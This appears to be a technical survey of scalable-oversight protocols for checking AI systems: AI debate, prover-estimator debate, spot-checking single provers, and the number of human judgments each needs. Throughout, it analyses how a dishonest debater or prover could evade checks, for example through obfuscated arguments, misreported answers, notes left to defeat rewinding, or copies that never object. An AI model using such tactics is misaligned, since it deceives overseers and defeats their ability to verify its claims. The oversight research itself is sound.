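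Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the record circuit lower bound as about 5n. As *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) explains, that figure is for circuits without XOR gates, and the record for circuits with all two-input gates was 3.1n. The 3.1n figure is relevant here because a judge can check an XOR gate as easily as an AND gate. That record rose during 2026. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, credit Mishra and Santhanam with 3.5n. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, cite a version from 3 November that reaches almost 4n, and prove a bound of about 2.4n for 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem.

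The usual technique is gate elimination, which fixes inputs a few at a time and counts the gates that become unnecessary. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), one formal version of it can't prove a lower bound above 5n. A DQC argument would be an attractive alternative because it concerns only what the judge can learn from a few bits.

AI systems proved several large results about circuits in late 2026, but not all of them bear on this question. Chukhin and colleagues note that OpenAI's fast algorithm for 3-SAT implies a bound of order n√(log n), which grows faster than any constant multiple of n. However, the bound is for a problem in E^NP, a class that allows exponential time, so the problem doesn't count as explicit here. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November.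 Those proofs concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and they don't give a bound for Boolean gates.

A third result may already have exceeded 8n. On 24 November OpenAI posted a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. One step in the proof is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians recognised this step as the first superlinear bound of its kind for Boolean circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked proof that extends the bound to circuits with any two-input gates.

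According to Faisal, the bound is n times a power of log n, where n is the number of items, but the DQC link counts input bits. A list of n different items takes at least n·log₂ n bits, so the bound is superlinear in bits only if the power is greater than 1. Go Check Yourself lists the value of a constant η, apparently this power, as still open. If the power is above 1, 8n is no longer a record, and a DQC bound would have to exceed log₂ n by an amount that grows with n to prove anything new about circuits. If it is below 1, a DQC bound of log₂ n + 6 would still set a record.

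The implication goes only one way. A function can need enormous circuits and still have a low DQC, as the hardest problems in PSPACE presumably do. Proving that a function needs large circuits therefore doesn't show that a judge has to read more bits.

### Experiments with judges who see little

The first test of a judge that reads very little was a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small classifier. The classifier, acting as judge, saw six of the image's 784 pixels, less than 1%. Even with four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

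Part of that gain may come from the format. Once the liar has committed to a false label, the judge only has to choose between two digits, so a random guess is right half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The judge also had an easier task than a DQC judge in one respect, because the agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about their values. But it relied on statistical patterns in a few pixels and had no rule that guaranteed a win for the honest side, so it could still choose the wrong label.

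Later experiments have used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about a story. The judge could read only the quotations the debaters selected. Language models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Li and colleagues describe the experiments with language-model judges as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges.

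The digit and story experiments don't test the logarithmic bound. Testing it would require giving the judge longer and longer inputs and measuring how much more it had to read to stay equally accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open question for debates between language models. A good test would also use tasks with explicit intermediate steps, because pointing to a single disputed step can't settle a debate about a story's overall meaning.

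## Prover-estimator debate: one judgment and a small reward

Every protocol so far relies on debater B finding the place where A went wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described arguments for which B can't do this. In their physics debates between people, cross-examination had worked against shifting definitions, but they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a few steps are fatally flawed but neither debater knows which ones. (Examples and figures in what follows that name no source are own working.)

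They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose A claims that it has no prime factors. A picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above X. B can run a fast primality test to confirm that a factor exists, but B would have to factor the number to know which half of A's argument is wrong. So B guesses, and A splits the chosen range again. If the ranges cover everything up to the square root, 1,024 halvings leave a single candidate, which a judge can check with one division. But a guessing B reaches the true factor with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, so the judge almost always finds, correctly, that the candidate is not a factor, and A wins despite making a false claim.

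The judge can't just reject arguments of this kind, because sound ones look much the same. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument is right, but so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one. A dishonest B can also claim that a sound argument must contain a flaw somewhere. Some of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the lowest level of these arguments, the two sides disagreed at most about whether a claim was nearly 100% or 96% likely, and a judge often needed to be 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

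Obfuscation also doesn't depend on special features of prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, A can pick any statement S that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both S and "S implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Barnes and Christiano give a slightly longer version that splits each statement again without adding errors. After ten rounds, A has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and B has no reason to attack one rather than another.

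### What full transcripts cost

Cross-examining a full transcript defeats obfuscation because B can rerun every step. This works only if the argument is short enough to write down, as Barnes acknowledged when a commenter suggested something similar in 2020.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how a recursive protocol could reduce the number of steps debaters write. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full transcript has a million steps. If debater A expands only the step that debater B disputes, they write 2,000. But if neither debater can tell whether a step in the solution is right without expanding it, A can include a false one. B must then either guess which it is, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, or expand all 1,000 steps into the full million.

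The same post explores letting B expose the bluff by inventing a similar problem whose answer it already knows. In the factoring example, B multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If A denies it as confidently as before, B reveals the factor. This doesn't work in general. For proof-of-work puzzles built from hash functions, producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

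### Betting on B's uncertainty

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which B only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. A, the prover, wins by showing that these estimates are wrong. The technical paper on the protocol appeared in June 2025, and the description below follows a July 2026 revision that corrected the paper's central definition.

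The debate has a depth d, the number of times A splits a claim, and a stability constant ρ, which is at least 1. The stakes start small and grow by a factor of ρ each round.

1. A answers the question yes or no, and B states the probability p that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw then comes out yes with probability p. If the draw matches A's answer, A receives 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. A bets that p is too low or too high, or declines to bet by calling it about right.
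3. A splits the claim into q subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining their answers.
4. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, which may depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the rule turns the answers into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the claim.
5. If A bet that p was too low, A receives the verdict minus p, multiplied by the stake for that round. If A bet that p was too high, A receives the negative of this amount. B's payoff is always the opposite of A's.
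6. A picks one subclaim, and B's probability for it becomes the new p. The debate returns to step 2.
7. After d splits, A bets once more, and a person answers the remaining question. This last bet has a stake of 1. If the question concerns part of a solution that A proposed, a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate supplies that part, so A can't tailor it to the dispute.

Now suppose A obfuscates by splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges. B gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. A has to pick a range and bet, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. If a judge checked the range at once, a bet that it contains no factor would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. A has nothing to exploit because B's probabilities reflect the uncertainty both debaters share.

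### Stability

A dishonest B could exploit the same leniency by denying a true claim while doubting each subclaim so slightly that every estimate looks reasonable. The protocol therefore requires that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the claim. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong verdict on the claim is at most ρε whenever B's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

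Suppose people would accept that a drug works if more than half of 300 published trials are sound and favorable, and 200 of them are. To deny that the drug works, B has to doubt at least 50 of those 200. If B always doubts the same 50, A picks one of them and wins a large bet. B does better by doubting a random 50 each time, because it then doubts each trial only a quarter of the time. The verdict is always wrong, but no single probability is off by more than 25 percentage points. The verdict's error is 4 times the largest error in a single probability, so ρ = 4. Li and colleagues get the same value for any claim that two-thirds of the published papers support. If people would accept that the drug works only if all 300 trials were favorable, a single doubt would change the verdict, and ρ would be 300.

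With one split and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 for the initial draw, 1/4 for the bet on the drug and 1 for the bet on a trial. Suppose A truthfully says that the drug works. B has three main options:

- B agrees and gives correct probabilities throughout. A receives 1/16 and gains nothing from later bets.
- B says that the drug certainly doesn't work, then gives correct probabilities for the trials. A loses the initial 1/16, but the trials imply that the drug works, so A's bet that B was too low earns 1/4.
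- B says that the drug doesn't work and spreads its doubt over the trials. The verdict matches B's claim, so A earns nothing from that bet. A then picks a good trial that B rates at 75%. A person confirms that the trial is good, and A earns 1/4.

B does best by telling the truth, which leaves A with 1/16. In general, an honest A is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

### The 2026 correction

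The 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of B's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. The definition covered only estimates that were within ε of the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers. It also required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors would shrink from subclaims to the claims above them. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes calls this a strong condition, because the error in a claim has to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims.

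A B that correlates its doubts falls outside that definition, so the old condition didn't apply to it. Suppose all 300 trials are favorable, and B says there is a 10% chance that all of them are fraudulent and a 90% chance that all are fine. B is off by 10 points on each trial and also on the drug, so the error hasn't shrunk. But once one trial comes out fraudulent, B gives the next a 100% chance of fraud, which is far from the truth.

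B can use the same trick against any rule whose verdict depends on the subclaims. It picks a set of answers that reverses the verdict and gives that set probability ε. Each estimate is then off by at most ε, and the verdict is wrong with probability ε, so ρ can't be below 1. The revision therefore uses the probability of each subclaim on its own and lets both errors and stakes grow by a factor of ρ per level. It also shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a known measure from query complexity.

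The correction changes the size of the reward. The preprint tied the depth to the input length n and guaranteed an honest A a reward of about 1/n. Under the new definition, the reward depends on how robust the argument is and how many times A has to split it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose A can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, and each split is ρ-stable. Then an honest A has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any B, however much computing power B has.
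- **Soundness.** For every strategy A might use, there is a B of limited size that holds A's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions that A answers correctly, and η is any positive number. A smaller η requires a larger B.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If A's argument is fragile, B can still keep A's payoff low when A is lying, but an honest A may not earn its reward either. The bound is also an average over many questions, so a liar might do well on any particular one.

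Theorem 6.2 combines the two parts into a statement about training. It assumes that A commits to a strategy and B then responds as well as it can (a Stackelberg equilibrium). A's error rate is then below 5ε (4ε in the preprint), provided that A has known and stable arguments for nearly all questions, and that η and the distance from equilibrium are each at most ε times the honest reward. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, an error rate below 5% means ε = 0.01, so training has to come within about five millionths of the equilibrium payoff. For comparison, the last bet alone can win or lose up to 1.

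### How many debates reveal the reward

Each debate uses exactly one human answer, so the number of judgments per debate is comparable to that of noise-free debate. But a trainer may need many debates to tell whether honesty is rewarded, because the average payoff to detect is 1/ρ^(d+1), while individual payoffs can be close to 1 or −1.

If the payoffs have a variance of about 1, the average over N debates has a standard error of 1/√N. The honest reward is as large as this error when

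N ≈ ρ^(2(d+1)).

For ρ = 2 and d = 10, this is 2²², or about 4 million debates and 4 million human answers. At five minutes each, the answers would take about 175 working years. Getting a signal twice the size of the standard error takes four times as many debates. For ρ = 1.1, about eight debates are enough, but the argument has to be so robust that its verdict would survive unless about 91% of the supporting evidence was wrong.

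Reaching the 5% error rate in Theorem 6.2 takes far more debates than detecting the reward. Measuring payoffs to within 1% of the honest reward requires 10,000 times as many, or about 42 billion. Training doesn't have to measure every strategy's payoff this precisely, but it does have to improve A using differences of that size.

The shape of the argument matters as much as its length. The table compares four arguments, each with about a million questions at the bottom. Three of them use a majority rule, which requires more than half of a claim's subclaims to hold. In those three, every subclaim of a true claim is true.

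| Rule at each split | Subclaims, q | Splits, d | Honest reward | Debates to detect it | Factor 2^(3q) in B's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves must hold | 2 | 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 4.4 trillion | 64 |
| More than half of 10 | 10 | 6 | 1/128 | 16,000 | 10⁹ |
| More than half of 100 | 100 | 3 | 1/16 | 256 | 10⁹⁰ |
| More than half of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1/8 | 64 | 10⁹⁰³ |

In all four cases, ρ = 2. For the argument that halves a transcript, asking people all million questions would require far fewer human answers than debate. For the majority arguments, debate requires far fewer, and wider splits reduce the number further. But wider splits also enormously increase the computation B needs (last column).

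### Reducing the noise

The estimate of 4 million debates assumes that payoffs vary a lot, but they may not by the end of training. If both debaters are honest and know all the answers, every probability B gives is 0 or 1, and every later bet has a payoff of zero. A then receives 1/ρ^(d+1) in each debate, with no noise. Payoffs are noisy if B is uncertain about the final question. When B gives 50%, the last bet has a variance of 1/4. When B gives 99% and is right 99% of the time, the variance is about 0.01, and the 4 million debates fall to about 42,000. If people disagree about the final question, some noise remains no matter how good B becomes.

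Trainers could also replace the random verdict in each intermediate round with its average under B's stated probabilities, which leaves the expected payoffs unchanged. If B is equally unsure in every round, this removes about a quarter of the variance for ρ = 2, and about 80% for ρ = 1.1 and d = 10. Alternatively, a model could predict the final human answer in most debates, while people answer a random sample to correct for the model's errors.

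A might add noise of its own, because it has no reason to decline a bet with an expected value of zero. A small penalty for betting would discourage this, but the penalty would have to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would cancel out the honest reward.

### What B needs

The revision bounds the size of B at O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) gates, where n is the input length and each gate may run A. The factor of 2^(3q) arises because B must represent a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims, so the theory treats q as a small constant.

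For the argument with ten subclaims per split, an input of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 6 × 10²² gates, leaving out the constant hidden in the O. The argument has only a million questions at the bottom, so B could check all of them with much less work. With ten subclaims per split, the bound exceeds the size of the full argument until the depth reaches about 53, when the argument has 10⁵³ questions. These numbers come from a general proof, and a trained B might need much less, but the theorem doesn't establish a saving at any practical size.

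The B in the theorem has access to all of A's knowledge, because B's gates can run A. In the comments on the 2025 post, a reader asked what happens if A can locate the flaw and B can't. Irving replied that the protocol needs B to have A's knowledge, for example because both are the same model or because B can read A's thoughts. The guarantee doesn't hold if A is a much stronger model than B.

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that their proof constructs B's strategies by online gradient descent, a standard method of improving a strategy in small steps. According to the appendix to the technical paper, nobody can run this algorithm, so it can't be used as a training method. It starts with uninformed probabilities and looks for a test by which A could distinguish them from the true answers. It then adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test, repeating until no such test is left. Each adjustment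 compares B's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims. Computing those answers takes exponential time, and they ultimately depend on human judgments. In the argument with ten subclaims per split, each subclaim from the first split has 100,000 questions below it.

The proof bounds how many adjustments the algorithm makes, and therefore how large the final B is. It shows that a B of that size exists, but not how to find it or how many human answers the search would use. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the post, wondered whether the existence of such a B might be too weak to matter in practice.

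In real training, B would have to learn from its own wins and losses. Since the guarantee depends on B responding well to A's current strategy, trainers should update B several times for each update of A. The extra updates require more debates, each ending in a human judgment that Theorem 6.2 doesn't count.

### Catching the same lies by sampling

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that avoids most of these difficulties for the same class of arguments. A gives definite answers to its subclaims. B checks whether the split is ρ-stable at those answers, and A loses immediately if it isn't. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, using weights chosen so that whenever A's errors are enough to change the verdict, B has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. In the drug example, if A falsely claims 200 favorable trials out of 300, at least 50 of the 200 must be false, so B has at least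 a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by picking one of the 200 at random.

The debate then continues with that subclaim, and after d splits a person answers one question. An honest A always wins, and a dishonest A loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. These guarantees hold for every question, not just on average, and honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does. B needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

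For ρ = 2 and d = 10, about 4,700 debates catch a liar with 99% probability. That is far below 4 million because an honest A never loses, so a single loss proves that A lied. If people answer the final question incorrectly 1% of the time, a loss no longer proves this, because an honest A loses 1% of debates and a liar loses about 1.1%. It then takes about 10,000 debates for the difference to equal one standard error.

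Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If human judgment is a black box, B and the judge together must make on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw with constant probability. The bound counts B's simulated queries as well as real human answers, so it doesn't rule out a debate that asks a person only once. Li and colleagues note that cross-examination of a full transcript needs only one human answer but requires q^d computation.

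### Which arguments are stable

In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She was referring to the difficulty of distinguishing an honest argument in which every step has to hold from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate limits the reward for the obfuscated argument, but the reward for the honest one is also very small. For an argument of 30 steps that must all be right, presented as a single split, ρ is 30 and the honest reward is 1/900. Detecting that reward against a variance of 1 would take about 810,000 debates, whereas a judge could check all 30 steps directly.

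Debaters might often find more stable arguments. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have made more use of independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that when enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment, a majority vote over the pieces gives a stable argument. Judging whether the evidence is independent is hard. If all 300 drug trials relied on the same faulty blood test, the majority would be wrong, although the rule would still look stable. People would have to notice the common cause, or the debaters would have to argue about it, and the protocol's count of one human answer doesn't include that work.

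Some knowledge may have no compact and stable justification. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Its translation of a sentence may depend entirely on patterns across an enormous amount of text. To measure how common such cases are, Pfau suggests asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

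## Single-prover proofs: the query count without a second debater

Prover-estimator debate works only if debater B knows roughly what A knows. Chen and colleagues remove B altogether. In their protocols a single AI system, the prover, has to convince a judge who trusts nobody. The number of human answers this takes is a measure of what the second debater saves. (Figures below that name no source are own working.)

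### What debate assumes

Chen and colleagues doubt that real debaters would be equally able or that one of them would be truthful. They worry more about the second assumption, which rests on the 2018 hypothesis that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. That hypothesis may hold for only some tasks.

Debate theorists have a good reply to the objection that debaters may differ in ability, at least for arguments short enough to write out in full. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided the honest side can run the program M and predict the human answers. Unequal ability becomes a real problem when the argument is too long for B to rerun.

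The reply on truthfulness is weaker. The theorems show that honest play wins, which is a reason to expect competitive training to produce it, but they don't show that either trained debater will be honest. If A and B are copies of one model and B never objects, the judge asks no questions and accepts whatever A writes. A single-prover proof can't fail this way because the judge doesn't rely on anyone to object.

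### When the verdict depends on every answer

A single prover can't always save the judge much work. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this using computations that output the XOR of many oracle answers.

Suppose M asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. The answers are independent coin flips, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer was the opposite, and then does exactly what an honest prover would do if that were the true answer. The parity it reports is wrong, but the judge can discover this only by asking that one question.

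A judge who asks v questions finds the altered answer with probability at most v/10,000, so the judge must ask at least 6,667 questions to accept every true claim and at most a third of false ones. In noise-free debate, B names the altered answer and the judge asks only that question.

In general, the number of judge queries has to grow in proportion to the number of answers that M uses, even if the prover and judge exchange many messages. The same is true if the protocol only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power, since this cheater does little more work than an honest prover.

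The proof uses random answers, and human judgments are not random. It therefore rules out a method that works for every oracle, but not methods that exploit some structure in human judgment or in the computation. The signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues use for privacy also avoid this limit, but they don't reduce the number of human answers needed.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues instead require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that altering up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Only altered answers count toward this limit. If an altered answer leads M to ask a different follow-up question, a true answer to that question doesn't count.

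Suppose M queries a lawyer about each of 10,000 clauses and accepts the contract if at least 9,000 are approved. Lawyers would approve only 8,899, but the prover claims that the contract passes. The prover must then misreport at least 101 answers, just over 1% of the total. If the judge picks 200 clauses at random and asks a lawyer about each, the chance of missing all the false reports is about 13%. With 460 clauses, it is about 1%.

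The judge could also sample clauses without any AI system, but would need about 3,300 answers to tell a contract with 89% approval from one with 91%, with a 1% chance of error either way. The prover helps because it commits to a report on every clause, so one wrong report is enough to expose it. Without a prover, one rejected clause doesn't show that the contract fails, because even a contract that passes has hundreds of rejected clauses. The number of answers grows with 1/ε with a prover and with 1/ε² without one, until the sample becomes a large part of the contract.

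| How the judge checks the contract | Lawyers' answers | Lawyers' time | A false claim gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clause | 10,000 | 833 hours | Never |
| Random sample, no AI system | 3,300 | 275 hours | 1% of the time |
| One prover, 200 spot checks | 200 | 17 hours | 13% of the time |
| One prover, 460 spot checks | 460 | 38 hours | 1% of the time |
| Noise-free debate | At most 1 | 5 minutes | Never, if B is honest |

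These figures assume that the contract is not close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which this rule can't satisfy because a contract could have exactly 9,000 good clauses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only on the given input.

The rule also accepts a contract with 900 bad clauses. Chen and colleagues' introductory example is a contract in which every passage has to be correct, but the computation that checks this isn't robust at all, since one altered answer reverses the verdict.

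### Keeping the prover to one record

Spot checks only work if the prover can't choose its answers after learning which ones the judge will check. The judge also has to know that M accepts on the claimed answers. For a simple count, the prover could send all 10,000 answers at the start and an ordinary program could add them up. But Chen and colleagues want protocols for computations so large that the judge can't read the record of answers, let alone rerun M on it.

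Their main tool is an interactive proof of proximity, which lets a judge test whether a long record has some property while reading only a few entries. But the judge may wrongly accept a record that lacks the property if it is within ε of one that has it, meaning that the two differ in at most a fraction ε of their entries. Robustness makes this tolerance harmless, because if the prover's claim is false, the true record of questions and answers differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every record on which M would accept.

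When M's questions don't depend on earlier answers, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover works out the full record. The prover and judge then run the proof of proximity for the claim that M accepts on this record. At the end, the judge has a list of entries to read.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the judge puts each question to a person to check the answer.
3. The prover gives a second proof, which involves no human answers, that M would really have asked those questions.

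The contract and the lawyers' opinions determine the true record, so the prover cannot adapt it. Any entry that passes steps 2 and 3 is almost certainly the true one.

Follow-up questions make this harder. Several slightly different first-round records could pass the proof of proximity, and each might lead to different second-round questions. A prover could wait to see which entries the judge asks for and then pick the most convenient record. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum of each round's record before anything else. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code, so two different records that are both close to the correct one can't share a checksum. For 10,000 questions in one round and ε = 1%, their proof suggests a checksum about half as long as the record, but it requires no human answers.

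The judge then runs one proof of proximity per round, working backward from the last. The errors permitted across all rounds must total less than ε, so the proofs for early rounds must be stricter, and the judge has to read more entries to check them. Ignoring constant factors, two rounds take 3 times as many human answers as one, and five rounds take about 11 times as many.

### The query counts

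Chen and colleagues give four protocols. In the table, σ sets the reliability (a false claim succeeds at most 2^(−σ) of the time), and d is the number of rounds of dependent questions.

| Computation | Cheating provers it resists | Judge queries | With ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no follow-up questions | Any | Order σ/ε | 100σ, times an unstated constant |
| Robust, d rounds | Any | Order σd/ε, times logarithmic factors | 100σd, times a constant and logarithms |
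| Robust, any number of rounds | Polynomial-time only | 2/ε, for an error of at most 1/2 | 200 |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial-time only | 1 | 1 |

For an error below 1%, σ has to be 7. The first protocol then needs 700 answers times its constant, which could easily exceed the 460 that plain spot-checking needs. In return, the judge never has to read the whole record.

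The third protocol uses cryptography to commit the prover to the record. The prover sends a short hash of the whole record, proves that M accepts on a record with that hash, and reveals 200 entries that the judge picks at random. Follow-up questions don't add to the query count because the hash already commits the prover to every round. However, the prover could cheat if it could find two records with the same hash.

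Guan and colleagues question whether oversight of AI should depend on cryptographic assumptions, which AI is bringing under closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a faster algorithm, conditional on those results, for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither result breaks hash functions, but the provers that people most need to check are also the most likely to find a way to break them.

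The judge also needs to make random choices. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that, if the shared setup string is short, there is no general one-message proof for robust computations that anyone could check deterministically with far fewer queries than M makes. So no one type of published certificate can replace live spot checks for every robust computation.

### One query, but not to a person

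The fourth protocol drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all of M's questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. If the answers are right, F(u) = O(G(u)) for every u. The judge picks a random u, has the prover reveal F(u) and G(u), and queries the oracle once.

As in the proof of IP = PSPACE, checking one random point almost always exposes a false claim. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, F and O(G) agree at no more than about a million points if the claim is false. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a random u is one of those points with probability about 3 × 10⁻³³.

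However, the same obstacle arises with human judgment, because G(u) is almost never a question a lawyer could answer. The protocol is better suited to databases, which Chen and colleagues note can be extended to low-degree polynomials by a standard method. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so answering the one query could mean going through the whole database. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

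### Rewinding the prover

The judge can also hold an AI system to its record by restoring the system from a saved state. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the judge saves a snapshot of the prover after it computes the record. To read each entry, the judge restores the snapshot and asks for that entry alone. The prover can't adapt its answer to the judge's other questions because it has no memory of them. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for the same reason. The guarantee fails if the prover can leave itself notes in storage that the judge doesn't reset.

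This requires no cryptography and works even against provers with unlimited computing power. The judge asks (ln 6)/ε questions, rounded up, which is 180 questions for ε = 1%. This number doesn't depend on how many rounds of follow-up questions M has. The judge accepts a false claim at most a third of the time.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. M showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether more than half of its answers matched a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of judge queries stayed between 74 and 80, with an error below one in a trillion. The count was this low because ε was about 0.3.

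They selected 50 images with a clear majority, so the experiment doesn't show how common robust computations are. They also point out that for a plain majority, the judge could have sampled about as many views itself, without the prover. The protocol is more useful when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, but they didn't test such a computation.

### Robustness and the Lipschitz condition

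Noisy debate restricts fragile computations through the Lipschitz constant K, which limits the effect of slightly shifting the probability of every answer. Robustness instead limits the effect of completely reversing a few answers.

A computation can have a small K and still be far from robust. If the conclusion about caffeine depends on one study out of 200, K is about 1, but reversing that one answer, 0.5% of the total, reverses the conclusion. When answers are consistent, though, an ε-robust computation has a K of at most about 1/ε. This is because shifting every probability by δ changes at most a share δ of the answers on average, so the chance that more than a share ε of them change is at most δ/ε.

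The difference matters most for contracts in which every clause has to pass. Taking the majority of 21 opinions on each of 2,000 clauses reduced K from 1,650 to 8.6. The majority vote does little for robustness, because reversing 11 opinions on one clause, only 0.026% of the 42,000 opinions, is enough to change the verdict. At 2/ε, the judge would need about 8,400 spot checks. Collecting more opinions per clause wouldn't lower that number much, because the total number of opinions grows as fast as the number needed to reverse a clause.

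Robustness also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If 10% of lawyers disagree with the majority on each clause, an honest prover will almost certainly fail at least one of 200 spot checks. The judge can fix this by asking 21 more lawyers whenever the first one contradicts the prover, and rejecting the claim only if most of the 21 agree with the first. For the 10,000-clause contract, this takes about 1,600 answers if the judge allows a 1% chance of missing a false claim. The most heavily tuned version of noisy debate needed about the same number for 2,000 clauses, although it enforced the stricter rule that every clause must pass. A second debater may therefore save very little human time when lawyers' answers are noisy and the rule is this tolerant.

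## Where the debaters' knowledge of human judgment comes from

In debate and in single-prover proofs alike, AI systems predict most of the human answers, and the query counts leave those predictions out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify this by having the debaters rely on "either pre-trained knowledge, or knowledge gained during self-play", so that the human cost of training equals the number of judge queries. This holds if the debaters can predict people well enough without any further human data. (Figures below that name no source are own working.)

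### Fifty billion simulated answers

In the noisy protocol, an honest debater estimates the probability of a yes at each step from 192 d² ln(100T) simulated answers. For K = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 50 million answers per step. If every step queries the oracle, each honest debater simulates about 50 billion answers per debate. This is 2,500 times as many as the judge collects from people in a dispute. At a thousandth of a cent per simulated answer, one debater would spend $500,000 on one debate.

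A language model can skip nearly all of this work, because it can read a question once and estimate how likely a person is to say yes. A thousand readings then replace the 50 billion samples. Drawing 50 million samples from the model for each question would only recover the probability it already has, without bringing that probability closer to the share of real people who would say yes. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the samples come from the human oracle.

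Leaving simulated queries out of the count is therefore reasonable if the probabilities the model gives are accurate. The proof requires each probability to be within 1/(8d) of the true value, which is about 0.08 percentage points for K = 1. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model is calibrated if people say yes 75% of the time on the questions where it gives a probability of 75%. But if the true figure is 60% for half of those questions and 90% for the other half, the model is off by 15 points on every question.

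A robust program and a more lenient judge make the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose each debater's estimates can be off by up to δ, and the judge asks enough people to make its own sampling error negligible. The judge has to tolerate reports that are off by δ, or an honest A could lose. B can safely object only when A's report differs from B's own estimate by more than 2δ, so a lie of up to 3δ can go unchallenged. Such lies can move the verdict's probability by up to 3Kδ. For the 2,000-clause contract with 201 opinions per clause, K is about 3.3 and M is almost always right, so the honest side is still more likely to win than lose as long as δ is below about 5 percentage points. It seems plausible that a good language model could predict lawyers that well on ordinary clauses, but not that it could predict them to within a twelfth of a percentage point.

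Pretraining helps less with questions nobody has written about, such as a new kind of clause or the unwritten standards of one company's legal team. Suppose these questions fall into 100 kinds, and all questions of one kind have the same probability of a yes answer. Learning each probability to within 5 percentage points, with 98% confidence, takes about 920 human answers per kind. That is 92,000 answers, or 7,700 hours of lawyers' time. Learning them to within 0.08 percentage points takes 3.3 million answers per kind. A developer collects these answers once rather than in every debate, but q doesn't include them.

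### What self-play can teach

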